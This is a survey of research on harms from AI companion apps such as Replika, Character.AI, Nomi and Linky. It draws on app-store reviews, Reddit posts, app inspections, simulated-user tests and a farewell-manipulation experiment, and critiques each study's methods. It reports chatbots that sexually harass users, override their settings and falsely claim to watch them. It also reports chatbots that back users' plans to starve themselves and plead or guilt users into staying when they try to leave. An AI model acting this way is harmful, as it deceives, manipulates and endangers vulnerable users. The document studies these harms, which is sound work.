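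Offering a choice of services, explaining the rules in advance and checking in afterwards are still only proposals. A company could test them without withholding help by giving every flagged user crisis information and randomly varying the wording around it. It would need to ask users some days later whether they had contacted anyone.

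## Reviews, forum posts and shared chats

App-store reviews and Reddit posts are useful for finding out what goes wrong with companion apps and when. People wrote them without a researcher choosing the questions, and there are many thousands of them, while interview studies have each covered a few dozen users.

### Complaints of sexual harassment by Replika

For *AI-induced sexual harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from the American Google Play Store, dated September 2017 to October 2023. They dropped very short reviews because they lacked context and long ones to limit processing costs, then used a sentiment program to identify 35,105 negative reviews. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the app. Human readers rejected 240 as mistakes, which left 800.

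The collection probably contained more such complaints than that. Apart from a test set of 500 reviews, people checked only those that the model had flagged. The length limit removed the most detailed accounts, and the sentiment step may have removed reviews from users who liked Replika but objected to the flirting.

| Complaint | Share of the 800 reviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence after the user objected | 22.1% | Carried on flirting after "no" and "stop" |
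| Unwanted photos | 13.2% | Sent sexual pictures or pressed the user for selfies |
| Sexual content used to sell subscriptions | 11.6% | Started a seduction, then asked for payment |
| Failed safety settings | 10.6% | Made advances on a user who had chosen "brother" |
| Advances early on | 9.9% | Turned sexual within five minutes |
| Disturbing role-play | 2.9% | Kept sexualising a user who said they were a minor |
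| Too vague to classify | 39.6% | Asked the developers to stop the sexual abuse |

Some reviews fall under more than one heading.

Complaints about early advances and failed settings are the hardest to blame on users. One companion offered a reviewer blurred lingerie pictures as early as the seventh message, saying it "missed" the reviewer. The reviewer who chose the "brother" setting did so to avoid being flirted with. Even some people who had paid for the romantic partner setting complained that the companion was far more aggressive than they wanted.

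Most of the reviewers quoted in the paper were disgusted, annoyed or disappointed. A few described panic attacks or sleepless nights, which would be actual harm, but the authors do not say how many. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors, including one in elementary school.

Reviewers are less reliable about causes. Some believed that Replika's staff were typing the messages or watching users through the camera, in some cases because the companion had told them so. Namvarpour and colleagues think the model made these claims up. The reviews are credible evidence that the companion said this, which is frightening in itself, but not that anyone was watching.

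### How the complaints rose and fell

The same study tracks harassment complaints as a share of each month's reviews. The share was never large, but it rose around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began sending selfies. At first, only female avatars sent erotic selfies. Male avatars began sending them in December 2022, and complaints peaked at 2.97% of that month's reviews. The paper dates the peak to December 2023, but this must be an error for December 2022, because the data end in October 2023 and the paper also places the peak just before the press took up the story in early 2023. After Italy's data protection authority intervened in early 2023, the company restricted sexual features and the share fell.

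This timing points to design because users' loneliness and attachment styles are unlikely to have changed in the autumn and changed back in February, whereas the product did change in those months. Complaints about unwanted photos were especially common in version 10.5 and in the months before February 2023. These also point to design, because a user's suggestive messages might prompt a suggestive reply, but the app can send selfies only if it has a selfie feature.

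There are other possible explanations, particularly for the fall. The restriction angered many customers, and a wave of protest reviews would have lowered the share of harassment complaints even if their number had stayed the same. For example, if 20 of 1,000 reviews complain of harassment one month, and the next month has the same 20 complaints but 1,000 extra protest reviews, the share drops from 2% to 1%. Monthly counts would help show whether this happened. Press coverage came too late to explain the rise, but it may have contributed to the fall by warning off people who wanted a platonic friend. The app's customers may also have changed during the autumn, perhaps because the new features attracted people who then found those features went further than they expected.

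The study's explanations for earlier increases are weaker than its explanation involving selfies, which is supported by many users' complaints specifically about pictures. The study links one earlier increase to Replika's adoption of more sophisticated models in 2020, and another to its later move from GPT-3 to a less constrained model of its own. Because one increase followed the arrival of GPT-3 and the other followed its replacement, the dates alone are weak evidence about which model was worse.

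### Chats that users shared

Reviews describe conversations, but many Reddit users post screenshots of them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, assembled 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 Replika users who had posted on the forum r/replika between March 2017 and March 2023. Software extracted the text and worked out who was speaking from its position on the screen. Two researchers coded a random 2,000 excerpts, and GPT-4o coded the rest. In total, 29.3% contained behaviour by Replika that the authors classed as harmful, and they sorted it into six categories:

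| Category | Share of harmful instances | Main types |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Sexual misconduct (16.3%), antisocial acts (10%), physical aggression (8%) |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard for the user's feelings (13.2%), control (6.2%), manipulation (3.5%), infidelity (3%) |
| False or misleading information | 18.7% | Wrong facts, false claims about itself |
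| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Insults (6.4%), biased opinions (3%) |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Encouraging or making light of drug use (4.5%), self-harm or suicide (2.9%) |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Suggesting that it had watched the user |

The examples labelled harmful range from Replika saying that the French Open is a golf tournament to Replika telling a user who planned to die the next day to do it mindfully. Zhang and colleagues distinguish actual harm, where the user reports being hurt or upset, from potential harm, but they do not give a figure for each. Users also invited some of the violence. In a popular challenge on r/replika, they handed their companion a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do.

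GPT-4o seems to have labelled excerpts as harmful more often than the researchers did. They found harmful behaviour in 454 (22.7%) of the 2,000 excerpts they coded by hand. At that rate, the full collection would contain about 8,000 harmful excerpts, rather than the 10,371 GPT-4o found. The model's labels agreed reasonably well with the researchers' overall, so the ranking of the categories may still be right, but the total is probably too high.

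The paper's most useful idea is to classify the companion's role by who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the companion took part:

| | Companion takes part directly | Companion encourages or allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Companion starts it | Perpetrator: insults the user without provocation | Instigator: brings up drug use and makes it sound attractive |
| User starts it | Facilitator: offers to help the user drink too much | Enabler: cheers on a user who mentions suicide |

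Zhang and colleagues do not report how often each of the four roles occurred. The share of cases started by the companion would have helped to estimate how much of this content was unprompted, though only roughly, because screenshots leave out the earlier conversation.

It is also not always clear what "starting it" means. Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues, in *I tell him everything that I do*, analysed 111 posts on r/replika and the 4,401 comments beneath them. One user started an erotic role-play scene, asked to be hurt and was content to be choked once, but the companion kept doing it, which the user had not agreed to.

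Zhang and colleagues hold the developer or the company responsible in all four roles, though the remedy differs. A companion that starts harmful behaviour needs better training data and closer testing, while one that goes along with a user needs a way to detect danger and step in. In practice, users do much of this work. Henriksen and colleagues found users advising each other to type "STOP", to vote down bad replies, and to write "touch" instead of "grab" because the companion might take "grab" as violent. Play Store reviewers complained that typing "STOP" and voting down replies often failed.

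### Dependence and benefit on Reddit

Research on dependence in posts about Replika dates to at least 2022, when Laestadius, Campos-Castillo and three colleagues published a study of mental health harms from emotional dependence on the app. Zhang and colleagues cite it, among other work, as evidence that a break-up with an AI companion can cause great distress and worsen loneliness. Replika has since changed its models and rules several times, so the study is now mainly of historical interest, but later posts describe similar attachments.

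The most favourable findings come from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum with more than 27,000 members. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify 1,506 of the forum's top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025. It found a clear net benefit in 25.4% of the posts and net harm in 3.0%. Reduced loneliness came up in 12.2%, and better mental health in 6.2%. One member with borderline personality disorder wrote that talking to a companion stopped their constant search for hidden insults and left them more energy for human friends, a plausible benefit that a count of complaints would miss.

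Some posts also described emotional dependency (9.5%), a weakened grip on reality (4.6%), avoidance of real relationships (4.3%) or suicidal thoughts (1.7%). The paper also lists 71.0% as reporting no negative effects, but a post that doesn't mention harm is weak evidence that the user wasn't harmed. The largest theme on the forum was pictures of couples, and people who post a portrait of themselves with their companion aren't being asked about their health.

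The forum also affects what people post. Membership is restricted, the rules require members to be supportive, and the top-ranked posts are the ones other members liked. Someone who regrets a relationship with a chatbot has little reason to post there, and their post would be less likely to rank highly. The labels are also rough. When the researchers repeated the labelling with GPT-5-nano, its labels agreed only moderately with the first model's.

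Posts about ChatGPT and other OpenAI systems made up 36.7% of the sample, compared with 1.6% for Replika, so the results mostly concern a general-purpose chatbot. More people said they had drifted into a relationship while using AI for something else (10.2%) than said they had sought one (6.5%). This is weak evidence against the idea that lonely people seek out AI companions and bring existing troubles with them, though lonely people can also drift into relationships.

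Posts on other forums seem less cheerful. In *Technically Love* (2026), Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi sorted 3,292 posts by people who disclosed a romance with an AI companion. The posts came from 24 forums between 2017 and 2025, but nearly all were from five forums about Replika and Character.AI. Only 6.1% were mainly about a happy relationship, while 20.2% were about risky or undesired behaviour by the bot. More than half were about technical problems or company rules.

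That 20.2% includes bots that forgot wedding dates, talked nonsense or even lost interest in sex, so it is not a measure of unwanted sexual content. One user, whose character had turned sexually violent and would not let them leave his house, wondered whether the trait "possessive" in the character's settings was to blame. It may well have been, but the user wanted a "healthily possessive" character, and the company decides how its model responds to the word.

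The odds that a post was about undesired behaviour fell by about 41% a year. The bots may have improved, but a surge of posts about filters and updates would also lower the share of posts about undesired behaviour, and posts about company rules did increase. The mix of forums also changed, from only r/replika in 2017 to 15 forums by 2024.

In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) searched eight communities for phrases such as "soulmate" and "can't live without", and used three language models to code 5,504 posts. Even so, only 45% of the posts were about the writer's own relationship with a bot. Of those, 33% were positive in tone, 18% were negative, 16% were mixed, and the rest expressed no emotion. Chang and colleagues found far fewer happy posts, partly because they gave each post a single topic. A contented user asking how to fix a bug would count as a technical problem in their study but could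 count as positive in Fabes's. All three of Fabes's models agreed on emotional tone in only 55% of cases, so small differences mean little.

### Teenagers who want to stop

Most of these studies contain little about teenagers, whom r/MyBoyfriendIsAI excludes. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, which Namvarpour and Razi also co-wrote, covers 318 posts about Character.AI by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. The researchers searched for words such as "addict", "obsess", "unhealthy" and "quit", used a language model to find posts by teenagers, and checked the results by hand. The posts date from before Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors.

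The most common complaint, in 18.9% of posts, was frustration at being unable to stop. Writers described an emotional attachment to their bots in 13.5% of posts and putting the app ahead of everything else in 12.6%. One writer had 89 hours of screen time in one week. The researchers found examples of all six features in a standard model of behavioural addiction: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, improves their mood, takes up more and more time, causes distress when it stops, conflicts with the rest of life, and draws them back after they quit. These examples were to be expected because the researchers had searched for posts about addiction, so the study is better evidence of what overuse feels like than of how many teenagers overuse the app.

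The posts offer some evidence that the problem lies in the product and some that it lies in the user. When these teenagers explained why they had started, they mentioned stress, loneliness or poor mental health more often than creativity or boredom. This suggests that existing troubles matter, although the study has no comparison group of teenagers who used Character.AI without difficulty. In 18 posts, the writer reported using the app less after making friends, finding a partner or getting busy with other things. In 17, the writer had cut down or left because tighter filters had made the app dull, including one who gave up when even hugs were blocked.

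Clumsy filters that annoy users may therefore help some of them stop, but they do not work for everyone. Six posts described trying similar sites, and others expressed grief over deleted characters, including one by a teenager who admitted that the dependence had been unhealthy.

### Why none of these shares is a rate of harm

These studies can't show the rate of harm among users, because none of them has the number of people who used the app in a given period or the number who were harmed. They count texts, and whether a person writes one depends on how they feel, where they post and who they expect to read it.

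Suppose an app harms a share *h* of its users, and harmed users are *k* times as likely to post as the others. If each person who posts does so once and mentions any harm, the share of posts that report harm is:

*hk* / (*hk* + 1 − *h*)

If a hypothetical app harmed 5% of its users, 34% of posts on a complaints page would report harm if harmed users were ten times as likely as other users to post there. On a supportive forum for the same app, where harmed users were only a fifth as likely to post, the figure would be 1%.

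The real figures for Replika vary even more. Zhang and colleagues found sexual misconduct in 1,678 (4.7%) of the excerpts they collected. The 800 harassment complaints are about 0.5% of the Play Store reviews that Namvarpour and colleagues began with. Dividing those complaints by the more than 10 million people who had registered with Replika by October 2024 gives less than 0.01%. As a rate of harassment, 0.01% is certainly too low, because very few people write reviews. The 4.7% figure could be too high, because people share the chats that shock or amuse them, and prolific posters count several times.

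Collecting more posts would not remove this bias, because a larger sample from a forum that discourages complaints would only give a more precise estimate of what people say on that forum.

Self-selected text is much better at showing that something happens at all than at showing how often. Scores of independent complaints from reviewers that Replika ignored their settings are hard to dismiss as one confused customer or one odd prompt. Posts can also reveal problems researchers would not have thought to ask about, such as a companion that claims to be watching through the camera. They are weaker evidence of what happens inside a company. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026) sensibly treats Reddit posts as accounts of how people experience a platform rather than as direct evidence of how it operates.

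Posts also rarely show what happened next. In the study by Chang and colleagues, 91% of the people who posted appeared only once. Someone who announced a happy engagement may later have become miserable, and a teenager who said they were quitting Character.AI for good may have reinstalled it the following week.

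## Inspections of the apps

Readers of user reviews and screenshots cannot see the poster's earlier history with the app. An inspector can avoid most of this problem by opening a new account under an invented name and recording what the app does. If a companion turns sexual after a new user has typed one word, the cause cannot be the user's loneliness or a message from weeks ago.

### Walking through an app

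The usual technique for inspecting an app comes from research on dating and hook-up apps. In *The walkthrough method*, Light, Burgess and Duguay describe how a researcher signs up, uses the app as an ordinary customer would and then tries to leave, taking notes and screenshots at every step. The researcher records where the buttons are, which questions are compulsory and what the words and pictures imply about the expected user. Leaving is a separate stage because companies often try to win people back as they go. Facebook, for example, showed departing users pictures of friends who would miss them.

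Inspecting an app without also interviewing or watching users can establish that a feature exists and that the company presents it to whoever signs up, but not that the feature harmed anyone.

Two teams inspected companion apps this way in late 2025. Brigham and colleagues searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "AI Companion", "AI Girlfriend" and "AI Boyfriend", and found 489 different apps that offered a relationship with a lasting character. In December they inspected 30: the ten with the most reviews, ten picked at random from the rest of the top 10%, and ten from the remaining 90%. One researcher went through each app without paying for anything, as John or Jane Doe, born on 1 January 2000, and sent the same nine messages. These began with "Hi" and "Will you be my friend?", moved on to "Tell me something sexy" and ended with "im depressed". The researcher then tried to delete the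 chats, the companion and the account.

In November, Rauh and colleagues studied only five apps, but in more depth. Their tester explored the free version of each app, then bought virtual currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and cancelled the subscription. The tester also left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see which notifications arrived. At least two researchers annotated each recording separately and then compared notes. The team made 575 annotations in all.

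Both inspections describe what a new customer saw on a particular date, and companies change these apps constantly. *Stumbling Blocks and Alternative Paths* (Duguay and Gold-Apel, 2023) reconsiders the method's weaknesses in light of such changes. Language models' replies also vary at random. If an app turned sexual in one new chat out of ten, an inspector who opened a single chat would miss it nine times out of ten. But if all 30 apps did so in 1% of new chats, an inspector who opened one chat in each would have a 26% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰). A single message therefore shows what an app can produce, but not how often. Buttons and menus are more dependable evidence, since most new customers see the same ones.

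### Sexual content and age checks

The clearest case of unprompted content came from Chai. On an iPhone, the tester typed "Hi" to a companion that had no sexual traits in its settings, and the app required the tester to confirm their age. Brigham and colleagues took this as evidence that the companion was trying to send something sexually explicit. A classifier may instead have misjudged a harmless greeting, but the user was not to blame in either case. The age check did at least come before the content. On Android, the check appeared only after the tester typed "Tell me something sexy", which made it a reasonable response.

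None of the other 29 apps sent an explicit message, even when the tester asked for something sexy. Two showed nude companions, one photorealistic and one cartoon, to a user who had not asked or paid for them.

Rauh and colleagues had a very different experience with Linky, which sent their tester dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive. Some messages were explicit, including "do you want to see some nudes?" Linky also lets people chat with each other, and the researchers could not always tell whether a message came from a person or an AI character. Turning off the notifications was difficult because there were at least four settings on two screens. The tester had registered as a man who wanted to chat with women, which may explain some of the erotic content, but such content began to appear before the tester had stated a preference.

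Brigham and colleagues inspected Linky a month later and recorded no explicit messages from it. The app may have changed, but their script was also short and left out paid features. An inspection that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that an app is harmless.

Of the 30 apps, 24 had an adult rating in the app stores, and five of those never confirmed the user's age inside the app. None of the five was among the ten most reviewed. Many of the age checks, such as asking users to state that they were over 18 or to enter a date of birth, were easy to defeat. Only Character.AI and Jupi AI offered verification by an outside company. This was optional at the time, and it brings its own privacy risks. Apps without an adult rating can also have companions. Grok, which offered them on iPhones, was rated 12+ in Apple's store.

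### Disclaimers and distress

Fourteen of the 30 apps displayed a notice that the content came from AI, and eight of these added that it was fictional. Nine apps put the notice at the top of the chat, where new messages soon pushed it out of sight. Only two kept it visible throughout. Nobody has shown that permanent labels or timed reminders would weaken an unhealthy attachment.

When the tester wrote "im not feeling well today" and "im depressed", no app displayed a helpline, a banner or any other help outside the companion's own reply. This is a gap, but many people who type "im depressed" are just having a bad day, and an app could reasonably wait for a clearer sign of danger. Brigham and colleagues left self-harm and suicide out of the script for ethical reasons, so their inspection does not show how the apps would have responded to either. Seven apps directed people in crisis to services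 such as 988, but only in their terms of service, where a person in crisis is unlikely to look.

The inspection also took place just before January 2026, when a California law began requiring these platforms to screen for suicidal thoughts and respond properly. Some apps may have added help since then.

The Dutch data protection authority was more critical after checking nine popular companion and therapy chatbots. DutchNews.nl's *Companion, therapy chatbots can be “addictive and damaging”* (2025) reports that the authority found inappropriate and sometimes dangerous replies to users who talked about mental problems, and that the chatbots rarely told people in crisis to seek professional help. The answers were worse in Dutch than in English. These findings fit the tests with simulated suicidal users. The authority did not name the apps, as IO+'s *AI chatbots jeopardize human connection* noted,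 so outsiders cannot repeat the check or warn a particular app's customers.

The authority also said that the chatbots can be addictive because they contain technology to keep users online, though it inspected the apps and did not study their users.

### Levels, rewards and subscriptions

Twelve of the 30 apps used levels. Most levels rose as the user interacted with a companion and could unlock features such as the ability to request photos. Six apps gave users virtual currency for watching advertisements, and three gave it for spending time in the app. Anna AI Sweetheart gave one "gem" for every five minutes, an incentive to stay longer.

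Levels were most common in the apps with the most users. Seven of the ten most reviewed apps had them, compared with two and three in the other two groups of ten. Weighting the groups by size gives an estimate that about 30% of all 489 apps have levels, compared with 40% of the sample. That estimate is rough because it depends mainly on ten little-used apps. A typical user's chance of encountering levels is higher than either percentage, because users are concentrated in the popular apps.

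Rauh and colleagues counted individual instances of each kind of design:

| App | Misleading, missing or late information | Skewed choices | Anthropomorphic design | Stereotypes and erotica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 19 | 3 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 18 | 33 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 25 | 4 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 58 | 13 |
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 51 | 2 |
| Total | 87 | 100 | 171 | 55 |

Of the 87 information problems, 54 involved missing or unclear information. Another 18 were misleading statements, such as the claim that a character had "infinite" memory, seven were false statements, and eight involved information that came late. All five apps delayed or obscured the fact that some features cost money. Paradot, for instance, displayed a message that the companion was forming memories, then showed an offer to upgrade when the tester clicked to see them.

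Just over half of the 100 skewed choices made one option more prominent than another, usually through the size or placement of buttons. Linky put its daily reward of free currency on the subscription page, so anyone collecting it would probably see the prices. Every app also had at least one default setting that made users lose time, money or privacy.

These counts do not measure how harmful the apps are, because an app with more screens gives annotators more to find, and a tiny "X" counts the same as a hidden charge. They also do not show that companion apps are worse than other apps. Many of these tricks also appear in mobile games, and the team did not inspect games, dating apps or shopping apps in the same way.

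The annotators sometimes disagreed about what counted as a dark pattern. They disagreed on four of the 87 information problems, eight of the 100 skewed choices and 11 of the 89 other possible dark patterns that fitted neither category. They disputed, for example, a character that thanked the user for a purchase and rewards for inviting friends. The disagreement rates are low partly because the annotators had already met to compare notes. A harder problem is that a dark pattern, by definition, harms the user, and the researchers had to judge that harm without asking any users.

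### Characters with lives of their own

The most common type of anthropomorphic design, accounting for 61 of the 171 instances, gave the character inner states such as emotions and desires. Another 46 presented the character as able to act in the physical world, for example by having it suggest a walk or a coffee together.

Rauh and colleagues traced 67 instances to the interface and 84 to the model's replies, and could not separate the two in the other 20. This distinction helps in judging intent, because somebody at the company chose to build each interface feature. A model trained on human writing may suggest coffee without anyone having planned it, although the company could train it not to.

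In Replika's diary, some entries about the character's day seemed to steer the user towards certain topics or more personal disclosures. Paradot gives its characters jobs and home cities. Among the apps that Brigham and colleagues inspected, Kindroid had a social feed where companions post pictures and updates, and Virtual Girl showed how far away each companion was, such as 24.9 km.

The annotators disagreed about only five of the anthropomorphic designs. For example, they were unsure whether a brain icon for the memory feature was too human. A more serious dispute concerned a companion that became more sensual after the user mentioned something non-sensual. Some annotators thought this was acceptable if the user had set the companion to be flirty. Watching the recording did not settle the dispute, which resembles the wider argument over whether users bring such content on themselves.

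Many users like human-like companions. Rauh and colleagues also searched Play Store reviews of the five apps for comments on human-like design, and found more praise than complaints for most of the apps. One Nomi reviewer called the character "cool and creepy". Listing an app's human-like features therefore does not show that they harm users, even if some of them make the app harder to leave.

### When the user tries to leave

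When the tester tried to leave a chat, two of the 30 apps displayed a message written as if the companion were pleading with the user to stay and suggesting that leaving would be "cruel". Neither app was among the ten most reviewed. Replika's screen for deleting an account showed the companion with its arms crossed and the words "Is this the end?"

Rauh and colleagues told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Linky's companion asked, "Why would you do that?", and Replika's asked what was making the user want to cancel. HiWaifu's reply was slightly guilt-inducing but ended with the character walking away. Paradot sent only a picture of the character with a blank expression.

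These were single replies, and human sales departments also ask customers why they are cancelling. Nomi's reply goes further, although the model may have learned it from ordinary human goodbyes. Because the pop-ups are part of the interface, they are better evidence of a deliberate attempt to keep users. Only an experiment can test whether either kind of plea keeps people chatting.

Linky, Replika, Paradot and HiWaifu did not clearly explain how to unsubscribe. This could cost customers money even if they had no emotional attachment to the character.

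### Simulated users on Replika

A tester who sends nine messages learns little about how a companion treats someone with serious problems. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) used a language model to play nine such people. Eight were a man and a woman with each of four conditions: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and an eating disorder. The ninth was an incel, a member of an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of a partner. A clinical psychologist chose the character descriptions from several drafts, and the model completed standard questionnaires in character to test whether its answers matched each character's condition.

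Each simulated user had a paid Replika account with a companion set as a boyfriend or girlfriend. After 40 introductory exchanges, the user raised a series of risky subjects. Some were specific to the user's condition, such as skipping meals, and others were the same for everyone, such as infidelity or violent sexual role-play. A second program checked each of the user's messages before it was sent and returned it for rewriting if it strayed from the character or the subject. The test produced 1,674 pairs of messages and replies.

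GPT-5 then assessed each reply in light of what the user had just said, and labelled it harmful if it encouraged or normalised something risky, reinforced a harmful belief or undermined safety. Juneja and Lomidze report that 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful, although their breakdown by type of user adds up to about 14%.

| Simulated user | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Eating disorder | 26.6% |
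| PTSD | 14.5% |
| Depression | 11.6% |
| Incel | 7.5% |
| Anxiety | 7.3% |

Most of the harm came from replies that agreed with the user. About 91% of all replies supported or mirrored the user, and only 1.4% refused or set a limit. When users stated a plan to do something risky or asked for help with it, 65.8% of the replies were harmful. One user wanted to eat nothing the next day, and Replika replied, "I'll support you in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what." It told another user, who drank every night to cope with flashbacks, that it would not let anyone interfere.

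Replika did better on some subjects. None of its replies in the four anxiety scenarios or the scenario labelled "active suicidal ideation" counted as harmful. In the latter, the user only admitted to thinking that others would be better off without them, which is much less explicit than a plan, so the result does not necessarily contradict the Singapore test, in which Replika did badly with suicidal users.

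The harm labels are less reliable than they appear. GPT-5 agreed with human judgments on 86.8% of the 250 replies checked by hand, but if about 15% of those replies were harmful, a program that labelled every reply harmless would have agreed on about 85%. The paper does not report how many of the replies that GPT-5 labelled harmful were actually harmful, which would be more informative. Random labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain the large differences between subjects, but the overall rate of harmful replies could be wrong by several percentage points.

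The set-up also made it hard for the companion to improve a conversation. The checking program kept the simulated users on the risky topic, whereas a real person might be talked out of it or change the subject. Because the simulated users brought up nearly all the dangerous ideas, the test mostly measured whether Replika encourages harm, not whether it introduces it. In one exception, a user felt guilty about being drawn to Replika while in a relationship, and Replika asked, "What if choosing me could lead to something better?" The simulation cannot show whether a real person would have laughed at that or left their partner.

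The researchers repeated the test on Character.AI with two ordinary romantic characters, deliberately avoiding those with names like "Toxic Girlfriend". The simulated users had the same descriptions and scenarios as on Replika, but 35.7% of replies were harmful, more than twice Replika's rate. This suggests that the rate of harmful replies depends considerably on the app. But within Replika, users with an eating disorder received harmful replies more than three times as often as those with anxiety, so the rate also depends on the user's problems.

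## Experiments that vary the design

To test whether a companion's pleas to stay work, experimenters randomly assign users to a version that pleads or one that doesn't. Comparing people who already use the two kinds of companion would not answer the question, because the two groups probably use different apps, choose different characters and want different things from them.

Suppose 1,000 people join an experiment and 200 of them are very lonely. If a computer splits them at random into two groups of 500, each group will contain about 100 very lonely people, and nearly always between 88 and 112. The split will also roughly balance anxious attachment, depression and traits nobody measured. If each group then uses a different version of the chatbot, and one group chats for longer or ends up more distressed by more than chance would explain, the version caused the difference.

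A feature may still affect lonely people strongly and everyone else hardly at all, and the average effect would hide that. Random assignment also protects against confounding only in the comparisons that the researchers randomised. Most of these studies report other comparisons, such as between heavy and light users, which have the same weaknesses as survey data.

### Manipulative goodbyes

Julian De Freitas, who studies marketing at Harvard Business School, and his co-authors tested what happens when a user says goodbye. He told the journalist Laura Karpas in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026) that they chose this moment because the user clearly wants to leave. Nearly a quarter of the users they studied on three companion apps said they were leaving.

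The researchers first audited six apps. A simulated user exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two people classified them. On average, 37.4% of the replies from five companion apps were manipulative: 59.0% on PolyBuzz, 57.0% on Talkie, 31.0% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellness, produced none.

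The definition of manipulation was broad. The most common type, about a third of the manipulative replies, suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a polite friend might also say. Without this type, the average share of replies counted as manipulative falls to roughly a quarter. The differences between apps are also hard to interpret. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so a clingy reply may be partly due to whoever wrote the character. Flourish does show that an app can let users leave without pressing them to stay.

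For the main experiment, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which the researchers had built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received one of six replies at random, five of which were manipulative lines taken from the audit. A button to end the conversation appeared, but participants could continue for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

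| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Curiosity hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressure to answer: "Wait, what?" | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
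| Neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The researchers describe the largest effect as "up to 14x", but the average of 3.60 messages after the hook is nearly 16 times the 0.23 after the neutral reply. "14x" may refer to the increase, because the additional 3.37 messages are between 14 and 15 times the neutral average. The researchers' multiples for words and time also match the increase. The multiple for messages is so large mainly because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral goodbye. The hook kept the average participant chatting for less than another minute and a half.

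To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked them how they had felt when they read the reply, and tested whether those feelings statistically accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hook. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after all five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because annoyed people sent a quick retort and left. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effects. This evidence is weaker than the evidence that the replies worked, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings.

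The researchers also read 250 conversations in which a participant had written again after a manipulative reply. In 75.4% of these, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely. For example, after the chatbot role-played grabbing one participant's arm, the participant suggested talking again after eight in the evening.

A further experiment with 1,160 people compared the hook with a neutral goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The hook kept people in the conversation longer, and it worked equally well after both durations. Average enjoyment after the longer chats was about 57 out of 100 with or without the hook.

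The last column of the table shows why a company might be tempted to use the hook. It kept people longest without making readers more inclined to quit the app, whereas restraint and neglect made them much more inclined to quit. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation. In his team's final experiment, however, readers rated the hook as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but didn't hold it against the company. A more recent summary of the research, HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), adds that curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they perceive an intention to manipulate them. This is some reason to think that warning users about the tactic could help.

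Pleas to stay may work differently on people who love their companion. De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that a companion that seems distressed triggers the user's urge to look after others, so leaving means both losing comfort and abandoning someone in need. He predicts that such pleas will work better on more attached users. The farewell experiments offer this theory little support so far, because guilt explained none of the effect and the line about existing solely for the user was among the least effective. But the participants were paid strangers who had known Jessie for 15 minutes, so few were likely to feel responsible for her, and none had faced the same plea every night for a year.

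### Voice, text and the topic of conversation

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer, more realistic test, in which a team from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers registered their questions in advance and paid each person $100 for completing the study, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

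The experiment randomly assigned each participant a form of chatbot and a type of conversation. The chatbot used ordinary text, a neutral voice, or an "engaging" voice with a more expressive tone and warmer wording. Some people got a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, some got an impersonal one, and others could talk about anything. The experiment did not randomize how much time people spent beyond the minimum.

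| Comparison | Assigned at random? | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging voice against text | Yes | 6.16 minutes a day against 4.35; slightly less loneliness, dependence and problematic use for the same time spent |
| Neutral voice against text | Yes | 5.56 minutes a day against 4.35; slightly less loneliness, dependence and problematic use for the same time spent |
| Personal against open conversation | Yes | Slightly more loneliness, but less dependence and problematic use, for the same time spent |
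| Heavy against light use | No | More loneliness, dependence and problematic use; less time with other people |

The last row, which is the easiest to misread, shows that people who used ChatGPT more were worse off at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for how they were at the start. But somebody whose relationship broke up in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more. The trial cannot distinguish this from harm caused by the chatting.

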